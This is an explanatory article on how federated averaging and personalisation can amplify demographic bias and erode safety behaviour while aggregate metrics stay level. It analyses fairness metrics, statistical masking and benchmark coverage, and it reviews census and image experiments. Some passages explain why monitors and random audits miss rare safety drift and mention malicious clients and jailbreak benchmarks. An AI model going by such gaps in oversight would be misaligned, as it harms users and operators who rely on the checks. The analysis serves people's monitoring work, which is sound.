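# Bias amplification and alignment drift in personalised and federated model training

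## What are federated and personalised training, and what is a silent failure?

In federated learning, many devices or organisations train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. The participants, called clients, send a central server changes to the model instead of the messages, photos or records used to compute them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google, with phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. According to Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Google has since used it for next-word prediction in its Android keyboard and Apple for speech recognition in Siri, while groups of hospitals have used it to train models on medical records and groups of banks on fraud data.

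Personalisation adapts a system to one client or user. Examples include a keyboard that learns its owner's slang and an assistant that remembers its user's diet. Operators can use personalisation and federated learning together or separately. They usually judge the outcome by an aggregate metric, a single score averaged over all clients, users or test items. A silent failure occurs when the model becomes less fair, less safe or less well calibrated (its confidence no longer matches how often it is right), but the average stays level or improves.

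### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds a model with weights $w_t$, picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them a copy. Client $k$ trains that copy on its own $n_k$ examples, often making several passes over them, and returns the resulting weights $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes the mean, giving each client a say in proportion to its data:

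$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples that the participating clients hold. The next round starts from the averaged model.

A made-up example with two clients illustrates the formula. The model has a single weight, which starts at 0. Client A holds 900 examples, and the weight that fits them best is 1. Client B holds 100, and its best weight is −1. Each client's error is the squared distance between the model's weight and its own best weight, so both start with an error of 1. Each client trains until it reaches its best weight and sends that to the server, which computes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. With this new weight, A's error falls to 0.04 and B's rises to 3.24. The average error over all 1,000 examples falls from 1 to 0.36, so an operator who tracks the average sees an improvement, even though the untrained model was better for B. Further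 rounds change nothing, because each client trains to the same best weight and sends it back again.

Every step in this example worked as designed. A weight of 0.8 minimises the average error over the pooled examples, which is the objective of federated averaging. If the server had used an unweighted mean, the weight would have returned to 0 and neither client would have gained.

It is not obvious that averaging should work for neural networks, which have millions of weights and no such simple geometry. McMahan and colleagues tested it on two networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on 600 images. The average was useless when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. The second result is the relevant one, because every round of federated averaging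 begins from a shared model. But both networks' images came from the same pool, so the test is weak evidence about clients whose data differ.

Clients' data usually differ. McMahan and colleagues assumed that the data on one person's phone do not represent the population and that some people use their phones far more than others. They reported that the method coped with such data and needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than the alternative they compared it with. This result concerns the efficiency of training and leaves open how the gains are distributed among clients.

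The average also depends on which devices take part. Phones train only when they are idle, charging and on wi-fi, and McMahan and colleagues noted that speakers of American and British English will plug theirs in at different times. In 2026, Daly and colleagues published figures from Google's older system to show how much better their replacement does. During 38 days of training a Japanese keyboard model on the older system, 35.5 million devices were available at some point and 8.5 million of them contributed. The older system's "average over clients" was therefore an average over about a quarter of the available devices, skewed towards those that were available often.

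### Adapters

Sending every weight back and forth is hopeless for a large language model. A copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 175 billion weights and takes up 350 GB. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing all of them and training a small addition, an adapter. Where a layer of the original model multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$, the adapted layer computes

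$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, can be very small. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size found in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries. At rank 4, $B$ and $A$ together have about 98,000. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original before training begins.

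With LoRA, Hu and colleagues cut the file they had to store for each adapted GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB and the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. A hundred adapted copies then need about 354 GB of storage, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full ones. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the model RoBERTa-large averaged 89.0 with LoRA and 88.9 with full retraining. Similar task scores do not establish that two models behave alike in other respects.

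In federated training, each client trains only $A$ and $B$ and sends only those. *Federated Large Language Models* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys many methods built this way. Averaging adapters can introduce errors because the model uses the product $BA$, while the server typically receives the two factors. Suppose each factor is a single number, and client 1 ends with $B = 1$ and $A = 1$ while client 2 ends with $B = -1$ and $A = -1$. Both clients have learned the same change, $BA = 1$. If the server averages the factors separately, it gets $B = 0$ and $A = 0$, and the merged adapter does nothing. FFA-LoRA, one of the methods in the survey, keeps $A$ at its random starting value and trains only $B$. If all clients share that value of $A$, averaging $B$ gives the exact average of the products.

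Adapters have mostly made federated language models practical for organisations with their own servers and for researchers who simulate the clients on one machine. They have not brought large models to federated training on phones in production. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, put the practical limit for training on phones at 10 to 20 million parameters and judged billions out of reach even with adapters. The system Google described in 2026 moves the training onto secure servers, and had so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters. Some research prototypes are designed for larger models.

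### Three routes to personalisation

One way to personalise a model is to train weights that belong to the client. In the simplest version, the client trains the shared model further on local data and keeps the result. In others, it keeps a private adapter or a few private layers alongside the shared ones. This approach combines easily with federation because clients can average the shared part and keep the rest private. Prompt learning is similar, but the client trains a short sequence of numerical vectors placed before every input and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Clients can average these vectors much as they would average adapters.

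Another method is to train on users' feedback. The training signal may be a rating, a correction, a choice between two answers, or behaviour from which the system infers approval. It can be collected while an agent is in live use. Training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of responses that users approved of. This also changes the weights, and if those weights are shared, one group's feedback changes the model for everyone. This training can also be federated, and FedLLM-Bench, a benchmark for federated language models, includes data for training on clients' preferences.

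The remaining route is to store memories and read them at run time, and it leaves every weight alone. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, write the agent's choice of action as

$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, p_u)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the outside world at step $t$, $h_t$ the agent's internal state and $p_u$ its picture of user $u$'s preferences. The agent builds $p_u$ from past conversations, feedback and explicit instructions, and revises it as it goes. Two users can therefore run the same model file and get different behaviour from it, and an inspection of the weights would find no difference. (Feedback can end up here as well, if the system writes it down instead of training on it.) Federated averaging has nothing to average in a store of text. The nearest counterpart is federated retrieval, a search across documents that stay with their owners,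 for which Yao and colleagues list a single entry.

Operators can combine all of this in one product. An agent is a language model that plans and acts through tools such as a browser or a mailbox, and an agent fleet is all the deployed copies that one operator runs. Each copy may have its own adapter and memory, and copies may share updates. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters at once from one base model, and reports that people had already made hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters.

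An operator's ability to detect failures depends on where the adapters are stored. An operator that hosts all the adapters can test any of them, so if it misses a failure, it is because it did not look for it. When clients train and keep their adapters locally, the operator may have no way to test them.

### What the server cannot see

Keeping data on the client does not fully protect it, because a model update can reveal the data used to compute it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model in which certain weights change only if the user has typed a particular word. Anyone who reads the update can tell which of these words the user typed.

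Secure aggregation solves that problem with a cryptographic method that lets the server compute the sum of the clients' contributions without seeing any one of them. In the two-client example, each client multiplies its weight by its number of examples, so A's contribution is 900 and B's is −100. Let all arithmetic wrap around at 10,000, as a clock wraps around at 12, so that B's −100 becomes 9,900. The clients privately agree on a random number, say 3,217. A adds it and sends 4,117, while B subtracts it and sends 6,683. Either number alone looks random to the server, but together they make 10,800, which wraps around to 800, the correct sum. The server obtains the total number of examples, 1,000, in the same way and divides 800 by it to get 0.8.

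With more clients, every pair agrees on such a number. If a phone drops out halfway, its partners' masks are left uncancelled. The full protocol therefore has clients exchange encrypted shares of their secrets, so that enough remaining clients can reconstruct what is missing. Bonawitz and colleagues designed it to tolerate the loss of up to a third of the users. This protection also prevents the server from distinguishing a round in which every client sent a small change from one in which a few sent a large change and the rest sent none.

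Differential privacy limits what the sum or the finished model reveals about any one client. The usual method caps the size of each client's contribution and adds random noise to the total. The strength of the guarantee depends on a parameter ε. Adding or removing one client's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^ε$, apart from a tiny allowance δ. Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google had launched more than thirty keyboard models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. The factor therefore ranges from about 2.7 to about 880,000. The upper figure is a very weak formal guarantee, but it is a worst-case bound, not a measure of actual leakage.

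Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server but leaves their sum exact. Differential privacy adds noise to the sum, but when the server adds that noise, as it did for those keyboard models, the guarantee depends on the server being honest. Operators therefore tend to combine the two methods.

Google's newer system instead has devices upload their training data in encrypted form to trusted execution environments, which are sealed sections of server hardware that the operator cannot look into. Only programs named in advance in a public log can decrypt the data, and the operator sees only what those programs release. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each arm, a model from this system used a third of the production model's privacy budget. People typed no more slowly and altered the keyboard's suggestions no more often. This is a good result for privacy, but both usage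 measures are aggregates, so they could have come out the same even if the keyboard had become worse for one small group of typists.

### Oh and Bui's taxonomy

In *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, Oh and Bui (2026) named the problem in this setting. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt. Oh and Bui consider clients who each train an adapter on a frozen model, and a server that takes the unweighted mean of the adapters. They sort the possible failures into six modes and three layers, according to where each is supposed to begin.

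| Layer | Mode | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Amplified bias | Training on skewed local data widens the gap between demographic groups beyond that of the starting model |
| Data | Confidence miscalibration | The model becomes confidently wrong on some clients' data, and averaging smooths the signal away |
| Model | Fairness collapse | Merging adapters fitted to different populations makes performance much more uneven across clients |
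| Model | Adaptation misalignment | An adapter that fits a narrow local task damages general abilities or safety behaviour |
| System | Out-of-domain degradation | A model specialised for one client does badly on the data of others |
| System | Alignment erosion | Small losses of safety behaviour, persona or factual reliability add up over many rounds |

The last of these is alignment drift under another name.

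The paper is conceptual. Oh and Bui define the modes, argue for them from earlier literature and rate how well twelve existing benchmarks cover them, but they train no model and observe no silent failure. Some of the literature they rely on is not about federated training, such as the finding that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can compromise a model's safety behaviour. The table therefore lists things to look for, but does not show whether any of them happens in a deployed system, or how often.

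The modes also overlap. Oh and Bui define amplified bias by its effect on demographic groups and fairness collapse by its effect on clients. If the clients represent distinct populations, such as hospitals in a rich and a poor district, a single event would count as both. Adaptation misalignment and alignment erosion both describe a personalised model that has lost some of its original alignment. Oh and Bui distinguish them by whether the loss occurs in one round or over many, but a single round is enough to satisfy their formal condition for erosion. Their condition for out-of-domain degradation has a different flaw, because it compares a model's performance on its own client's data with its performance on another client's data, but never with the starting model's performance. If the second client's data are harder, the condition holds even though nothing has degraded.

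Their more interesting claim is that silent failures are distinctive because the privacy design itself makes them less likely to be noticed. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates where problems would first appear. The server often has no test data resembling a given client's. It also does not see what the personalised models write, so it cannot score each one for compliance with safety rules. A company that fine-tunes a model in its own data centre faces none of these obstacles.

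This description seems right for the personalised copies but goes too far for the shared model. In ordinary federated averaging, the server holds the averaged model, so its operator can test it with any prompt, including harmful requests, without accessing anyone's data. But the operator doesn't know how the model performs for groups whose data the server has never seen, and can't inspect the adapters that stay with the clients. Even these limits depend on the system. Google's secure servers can run evaluation programs as well as training programs on clients' encrypted data, so an operator could in principle measure a fairness gap there and release only the noisy result. The 2026 runs that Daly and colleagues report are all training runs.

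## How are amplified bias and drifted alignment measured, and why do averages miss them?

An operator can choose among several definitions of a fairness gap, and these can give conflicting results for the same model. Measuring amplification also requires choosing a baseline, because a bias is amplified only if it is larger than the baseline.

### Gaps between groups

Take a made-up lender whose model decides on 200 loan applications, 100 from each of two groups.

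| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 54 (90%) | 30 (75%) |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Approved among those who would default | 8 (20%) | 12 (20%) |
| All approvals | 62 (62%) | 42 (42%) |

The demographic parity gap is the difference in how often the groups get the favourable outcome. In the notation of Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, with $\hat{Y}$ for the model's decision and $A$ for the applicant's group, it is

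$$\Delta^{DP} = \max_{a,a'} \left|\Pr(\hat{Y}=+ \mid A=a) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=+ \mid A=a')\right|$$

For the lender this is 0.62 − 0.42 = 0.20. The equalised odds gap compares only people whose true outcome $Y$ is the same:

$$\Delta^{EO} = \max_{a,a',y} \left|\Pr(\hat{Y}=+ \mid A=a, Y=y) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=+ \mid A=a', Y=y)\right|$$

The approval rates differ by 0.15 among applicants who would repay and are equal among those who would default. The formula uses the larger difference, so the gap is 0.15.

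Now suppose the lender buys a model that approves exactly the people who would repay. The equalised odds gap falls to 0, but the demographic parity gap is still 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Whether that gap is a problem depends on why group B repays less often, which neither formula includes.

Both formulas also tend to make small clients look less fair than they are. They take the maximum of absolute values, so random error can only push a gap of zero upwards. If a model approves exactly half of each group, the measured gap will average about 0.056 when an auditor checks 100 people from each group, and about 0.018 when the auditor checks 1,000. Gaps measured client by client will therefore tend to exceed a gap measured on everyone's pooled data, even if the model treats everybody alike.

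Researchers avoid this problem by giving each client plenty of data. Chang and Shokri gave every party in their census experiments 2,000 test examples. *FedFACT* (2025), which presents a method for controlling fairness in federated training, used only two clients for one dataset and five for the others so that each client had enough examples for an estimate. An operator with thousands of small clients cannot do this.

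### Bias amplification

A fairness gap describes one model. To find out whether training made a bias worse, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, compare the model's predictions with the true labels. Their score averages over every group $a$ and every label $t$:

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A\to T} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{a,t}\left[y_{at}\Delta_{at} - (1-y_{at})\Delta_{at}\right]$$

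$$\Delta_{at} = P(\hat{T}_t=1 \mid A_a=1) - P(T_t=1 \mid A_a=1)$$

Here $\Delta_{at}$ is the rate at which the model applies label $t$ to group $a$, minus the rate in the true labels. The indicator $y_{at}$ is 1 if the label and the group occur together more often than they would by chance, and 0 otherwise. The score is positive when the model pushes rates further in the direction the data already lean.

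One of their examples, with labels added here, has 90 photos of men, 30 of whom are cooking, and 30 photos of women, 20 of whom are cooking. A crude model predicts that every woman is cooking and no man is. For women, the predicted rate is 1 and the true rate is 2/3, so $\Delta$ is 1/3, and $y$ is 1 because women in this set cook more than average. For men, $\Delta$ is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3 and $y$ is 0, so the minus sign in the formula changes the value to 1/3. The average of the two values is 1/3, a strong amplification.

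An older metric, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2017, gives −0.6 for the same predictions. It uses the gender split within the cooking photos, where 30 of the 50 people are men only because the set has three times as many men as women. It therefore treats cooking as a male activity, so a model that assigns all the cooking to women appears to have reduced the bias.

In the score's name, $A \to T$ means that the person's group affects the predicted activity. A companion score, $T \to A$, covers the reverse. Zhao and colleagues had found that men made up 70% of the people in photos with keyboards but 83% in a model's predictions. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two directions and found that the model was missing keyboards in photos of men. The excess of men came from its gender predictor, which labelled too many people near keyboards as men, so retraining the object detector would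 not have addressed it.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* that a score of zero means the predictions are as biased as the labels, not that they are unbiased. The lender's model scores zero. It approves 62% of group A, where 60% would repay, and 42% of group B, where 40% would. Because group A is more likely to repay, its extra 0.02 counts as amplification, while group B's counts as a reduction, and the two cancel. The score does not reflect the model's equalised odds gap of 0.15. Wang and Russakovsky found the same pattern in real data from COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Amplification was close to zero at almost every threshold, but the false alarm rate differed widely between two racial groups.

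The score also struggles with balanced data. If exactly half of the people in the cooking photos are women, there is no lean to amplify. But Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, note that women in those photos might wear hairnets more often than men, and a model could learn to associate hairnets with women even though nobody had labelled the hairnets. Their alternative trains a small auxiliary model to guess the label from the group, first with the true labels and then with the main model's predictions. If it succeeds with quality $\Psi^D$ on the true labels and $\Psi^M$ on the predictions, the amplification is

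$$\text{DPA} = \frac{\Psi^M - \Psi^D}{\Psi^M + \Psi^D}$$

This measures relative change. A bias that grows from 0.90 to 0.95 scores about 0.03, while one that grows from 0 to 0.05 scores 1, the maximum. Tokas and colleagues consider that an advantage because a new bias is more worrying than a slight increase in an old one. A drawback is that a bias that grows from 0 to only 0.0001 also scores 1.

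One measurement from one training run is weak evidence, whichever metric is used. Random choices in training can change a model's fairness considerably while barely changing its accuracy. Even so, Wang and Russakovsky found that 25 of 48 recent fairness papers gave no error bars. Hall and colleagues found that amplification in image classifiers could also vary greatly within a single run. Early in training, it was high if a photo's group was easier to recognise than its class, and negative if the class was easier. If federated models behave similarly, the result could depend on which training round is measured.

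### Amplified compared with what?

Some tasks have no true labels to compare outputs with. A language model that fills the gap in "The [blank] went on a walk" has no correct answer to match, so the researcher must decide how often each word ought to appear. To test how much this decision matters, Wang and Russakovsky had a language model called FitBERT fill in pronouns for various occupations, then scored the same outputs against four baselines.

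| Assumed correct share of pronouns | Amplification score |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of "he" and "she" | 0.137 |
| Equal shares of "he", "she" and "they" | 0.091 |
| Shares found in English Wikipedia | 0.037 |
| Shares of men and women in the US workforce, 2016 | −0.125 |

The model goes from clearly amplifying bias to clearly reducing it, even though its outputs stay the same. Even the negative score leaves room for concern, because it is an average over occupations and FitBERT still favoured "he" overall.

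Federated training has four plausible baselines for measuring bias, including the training data and the starting model. Comparing a model with its training data shows whether it exaggerates patterns in that data. Comparing it with the starting model, as Oh and Bui do, shows whether adaptation made the bias worse, but this test is easy to pass if the starting model was already badly biased.

A client deciding whether to take part will care more about its standalone model, which it could have trained alone. To isolate the effect of federation, one would compare the federated model with a model trained on all the clients' data in one place. Chang and Shokri computed both for 51 parties, one for each of the 50 US states and Puerto Rico, that predicted people's income from census data. The table gives equalised odds gaps averaged over the parties, with the standard deviation across five runs in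 brackets.

| Groups compared | Standalone models | Pooled-data model | Federated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.506 (0.026) | 0.478 (0.013) | 0.514 (0.021) |
| Sex | 0.146 (0.007) | 0.177 (0.030) | 0.198 (0.007) |

For race, the federated model is about as biased as the standalone models and more biased than the pooled one. For sex, it is clearly more biased than the standalone models, but it differs from the pooled model by 0.021, which is less than the pooled model varies between runs. So the claim that federated training amplified the bias holds for race only when the baseline is the pooled model, and for sex only when the baseline is the standalone models.

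In production, the operator cannot train a pooled model as a baseline, because clients adopted federated learning to avoid pooling their data. Only researchers who simulate a federation can make that comparison. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026), a benchmark, does so by training pooled, single-institution and federated language models with the same budget and evaluating them on the same metrics. A client can train a standalone model if it is willing to spend the extra compute. The starting model requires no extra training and is available to everyone, so it is probably the most practical baseline for routine monitoring.

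### Differences between clients and compliance with rules

Oh and Bui propose measures for their failure modes that would work for language models as well as for loan decisions. Their group measure is

$$\text{Bias}(\mathcal{F}) = |M(\mathcal{F}, g_a) - M(\mathcal{F}, g_b)|$$

where $M$ is any performance score of the model $\mathcal{F}$ and $g_a$ and $g_b$ are two demographic groups. $M$ could be accuracy, or the toxicity of the text that the model writes about each group. That flexibility means that a bare statement of "the gap" is incomplete. With accuracy as $M$, the lender's model is right about 86 people in group A and 78 in group B. The gap is 0.08, the third value so far for the same 200 decisions.

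For unevenness across clients they use the standard deviation of $M$ over all $K$ clients:

$$\text{Disp}(\mathcal{F}) = \text{std}\left(M(\mathcal{F}, P_1), \ldots, M(\mathcal{F}, P_K)\right)$$

$P_k$ is the distribution of client $k$'s data. Fairness collapse means that this spread becomes much larger than it was for the starting model, beyond what legitimate differences between clients explain. Oh and Bui give no threshold for "much larger" and no procedure for deciding which differences are legitimate. For example, a hospital with an old scanner will get worse results from any model. Comparing the spread before and after training removes some of that effect, but not all if training also improves results more on better scans.

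The spread also fails to show a drop in score that all clients share. If every client falls from 0.90 to 0.70, the standard deviation is zero before and after. If a few clients improve dramatically and none get worse, the spread rises and the formula wrongly counts the change as a collapse. Reporting the mean and the lowest client scores alongside the spread would resolve both cases.

Alignment needs a different kind of measure because there is often no single right answer. Oh and Bui give each behavioural rule $c$ its own compliance score $S(\mathcal{F}, c)$ between 0 and 1. Such rules might include refusing requests for help with a weapon or keeping to an assigned persona. A reward model, a second model trained on human judgements, assigns the scores. Alignment has eroded if the score falls below that of the starting model.

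Keeping a separate score for each rule is the valuable part of this proposal. Suppose a model has 20 rules and its compliance with one of them drops from 0.98 to 0.70. Its average over all the rules falls by only 0.014, which would be easy to dismiss as noise. But the scores depend on the quality of the prompts and the scorer. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful requests, so the test needs harmless requests too. Personalisation also changes how a model writes, which may make scores less reliable if the reward model was trained on a different style.

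### How an average hides a loss

Imagine that a shared model scores 0.90 for every client. After another month of training, 95% of clients score 0.91 and the other 5% score 0.75. The new mean is

$$0.95 \times 0.91 + 0.05 \times 0.75 = 0.902$$

The operator's dashboard shows a small improvement, although one client in twenty has lost a sixth of its performance. The loss does show up in the standard deviation across clients, which has risen from 0 to about 0.035.

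If a share $p$ of clients lose $\ell$ each and the rest gain $g$ each, the mean still rises whenever $(1-p)g > p\ell$. If 5% of clients lose, their loss can be up to 19 times the others' gain. If the operator weights the mean by data and those clients hold only 1% of the examples, their loss can be up to 99 times the others' gain. Oh and Bui call this effect statistical masking.

Averages can hide errors even when those errors aren't confined to a small minority, because errors in opposite directions can cancel between two halves of a federation. This can happen with expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration. It sorts answers into bins by the model's stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose two clients with equal amounts of data use a model that is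 always 80% confident, and it is right 90% of the time for one client and 70% for the other. The calibration error is 0.10 for each client. Over the combined data, the model is right 80% of the time, so the measured error is zero.

Fairness gaps cancel in the same way. Say a shared model approves 60% of men and 40% of women at one bank, and the reverse at a second bank with as many men and as many women as the first. Across both banks it approves half of each sex, so the demographic parity gap is zero. Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusion of fairness" in *FeDa4Fair*. They distinguish clients that are biased against different values of one attribute, such as two ethnic groups, from clients that are biased on different attributes, such as race at one and sex at another. In the second case, an audit of the combined data that looks only at sex will miss the racial bias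 and may understate the sex bias.

### Why random checks miss rare faults

An operator that is allowed to read conversations could check a sample of them instead of relying on averages, but it may need a large sample to find a rare fault. Suppose a personalised assistant gives dangerous advice to 5% of its users, in 1% of their conversations, and never to anyone else. If all users talk to it equally often, the fault appears in one conversation out of 2,000. A reviewer would have to read about 5,990 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of missing it in $n$ conversations is $(1 - 0.0005)^n$. If the reviewer sampled at random from only the affected users' conversations, 299 would be enough.

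The random sample has to be twenty times as large because 95% of conversations come from users who never encounter the fault. Its 5,990 conversations include about 300 from the affected group, nearly the same number as the targeted reviewer reads. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises the fault every time. A reviewer who overlooks half the cases needs to read about twice as many conversations.

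Seeing a fault once does not show whom it affects. If the other 95% of users meet the same fault in 0.1% of their conversations, the random sample will contain about three cases from the affected group and six from everyone else. The operator has about nine bad conversations and no obvious reason to suspect a pattern, even though the risk is ten times as high for one group. Sorting the conversations by group would show the difference, but three cases are too few to measure it precisely.

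Sorting conversations by group saves little reading if the operator doesn't know which group to examine. Drawing 299 conversations from each of twenty equally large groups takes 5,980 in all, practically the same as the random sample. To read substantially fewer, the operator needs a good guess about where to look, and in federated systems the operator often lacks that kind of information.

### What existing benchmarks cover

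To find out whether standard tests would catch such failures, Oh and Bui compared twelve benchmarks. Six are for federated learning. LEAF and FLamby test training on clients with uneven data, and FLamby uses medical data divided by institution. FedScale and FLHetBench focus on the devices and the computing system, PFLlib is a library of personalisation algorithms, and FedLLM-Bench covers language models. The other six are centralised and assume direct access to the model. HELM and BIG-bench test language models broadly, DecodingTrust and TrustLLM test several aspects of trustworthiness, and JailbreakBench and HarmBench test whether a model can be made to comply with harmful requests.

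A benchmark counts as measuring a failure mode directly if its official scripts report a suitable metric. It gets partial credit if someone could derive the metric from the standard outputs with little work, or if the metric covers only some of the tasks. Counting up their ratings gives this picture:

| Failure mode | Federated: direct | Federated: partial | Centralised: direct | Centralised: partial |
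|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified bias | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Confidence miscalibration | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fairness collapse | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation misalignment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Out-of-domain degradation | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment erosion | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The federated benchmarks are best at measuring differences between clients, and the centralised ones are best at measuring model outputs. No federated benchmark measures calibration even partially, and only FedLLM-Bench among them measures alignment erosion at all. Oh and Bui conclude that no single benchmark in their set covers both client differences and model outputs.

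They also warn that the ratings involve "interpretive judgment", and have published their rubric and worksheets so that others can check them. Some of the ratings look debatable. PFLlib gets no credit, although they describe it in their notes as supporting the evaluation of generalisation across clients, which resembles out-of-domain performance. JailbreakBench gets full credit for alignment erosion, but erosion is a change over time, so an operator would have to run the benchmark on both the starting model and the later one to measure it. None of the centralised benchmarks gets any credit for adaptation misalignment. If running a benchmark twice is acceptable, DecodingTrust should get some, because it could be run before and after a round of fine-tuning.

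For the shared model, the divide is also narrower in practice than in the table, because the operator can run HarmBench on it after every round.

Newer projects each fill in a different part of the table. *FlowerTune* (Gao, Scamarcia and colleagues, 2025) compares 26 language models after federated fine-tuning for general knowledge, finance, medicine and programming. It reports accuracy, the share of programs that work at the first attempt, data traffic and memory use. The performance scores are still averages. One small model, Llama 3.2 1B, averaged 1% on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, where blind guessing would get 25%. It had probably stopped answering in the format that the script expects, but accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish a formatting fault from lost knowledge.

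Heilmann and colleagues built a library that divides a dataset among clients and gives each client a chosen bias, so that researchers can measure every client's fairness gap and not just the server's. The twelve datasets they prepared contain census records and photographs of faces. The library also accepts text, so researchers could extend the approach to language models.

*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) measures behaviour, scoring both the safety and the usefulness of federated language models. In its experiments, 30% of the clients deliberately send harmful updates, whereas silent failures arise among clients who mean no harm. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a framework for federated training on human preferences, comes closer to ordinary use. It scores fairness across groups of people and separately examines the groups that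 the model serves worst. That would expose the masked 5% in the example above, provided that the groups match the people who are losing out.

Much of this research relies on artificial clients. The review *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) found that most papers split up an ordinary centralised dataset, and that fewer than 10% test their fairness methods on data from the intended domain. The spread between artificial clients partly reflects how the researcher divided the records among them.

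## Does federated averaging amplify bias?

Federated averaging can amplify bias, but the most thorough experiment on the question found that it did so on some tasks and reduced bias on others. Chang and Shokri ran the experiment on US census records, which are already divided by place, so their parties were less artificial than most. Each of the 51 parties had 1,000 people's records for training, and all of them took part in every round. This rules out other unfairness that could come from some parties having more influence because they hold more data, or from some missing rounds.

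The models were small neural networks with two layers of weights. They predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, had a job, or had public health insurance. Sex and race were among the inputs, which matters for the mechanism.

### Results on census records and images

On the income task, federation raised the parties' average accuracy from 0.738 when each trained alone to 0.785, almost matching the 0.787 of a model trained on everyone's pooled data. But it also widened the equalised odds gap between the sexes from 0.146 to 0.198, a failure the parties would miss if they checked only accuracy.

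More than half of that rise would have occurred if the parties had pooled their data instead of using federation. The pooled model had a gap of 0.177, which accounts for 0.031 of the 0.052 increase. The remaining 0.021 is, as noted earlier, less than the pooled model varies between runs. The demographic parity gap, which is steadier, rose from 0.167 in the standalone models to 0.203 with pooling and 0.217 with federation. None of these figures varied by more than 0.008, so the small increase from pooling to federation is probably real.

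The standard deviations are in some doubt. In an appendix, Chang and Shokri repeat the same average gaps, but the standard deviations for equalised odds are seven to ten times as large, and the caption again attributes them to five runs. The larger numbers may describe differences among the 51 parties, in which case the smaller ones are still valid. If they instead described differences between runs, even the full rise from 0.146 to 0.198 would be hard to distinguish from noise.

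The other tasks give a more favourable picture of federation. These are the equalised odds gaps, with a task on celebrity photographs added at the end:

| Task and groups | Standalone models | Pooled-data model | Federated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance, race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Health insurance, sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Employment, race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Employment, sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
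| Age from photographs, sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

On health insurance and employment, every gap fell. Accuracy rose from 0.683 to 0.709 on health insurance and from 0.759 to 0.823 on employment. Federation did at least as well as pooling in all four comparisons. Chang and Shokri write in their abstract that bias is higher in federated learning than in centralised training, which is true of their income and photograph results but not of the health insurance and employment results.

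Four data sources are too few to settle why the income task was different. Heterogeneous data may be the reason, since the parties' shares of each demographic group varied a lot on that task and much less on the other two census tasks. The results on the photographs are evidence against this explanation. Chang and Shokri divided the photographs among the parties at random, so the parties' data were alike, but the federated gap was still the largest of the three. The federated model was also more accurate than the pooled one there (0.863 against 0.852), so the two may not have been equally well trained.

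The choice of averaging method seems to matter less. Chang and Shokri repeated the income task with five alternatives to federated averaging, and four of them produced a gap between the sexes of 0.199 to 0.203. The fifth, Scaffold, reduced the gap to 0.099, but probably because it had learned less, as its accuracy of 0.695 was below what the parties achieved alone.

They also tested the diagnosis of skin lesions from images held by four medical centres. At all four, the difference in accuracy between male and female patients was wider in the federated model than in the standalone models. Accuracy also fell at all four, at one of them from 0.717 to 0.536, so the damage from federation would have been easy to notice.

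### How one party's bias reaches the others

The income averages hide opposite effects on different parties. Most parties got a more biased model from the federation than they had trained alone, while the parties that were most biased on their own got a fairer one. Chang and Shokri report a strong correlation between a party's standalone fairness gap and its improvement from joining, and treat it as a sign that bias spreads.

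On its own, this correlation is weak evidence, because it would appear even if no bias had spread. The improvement is the standalone gap minus the federated gap. If the shared model had a gap of exactly 0.20 on every party's data, a party that started at 0.30 would improve by 0.10 and one that started at 0.10 would worsen by 0.10. The correlation would be perfect whatever caused the 0.20 gap.

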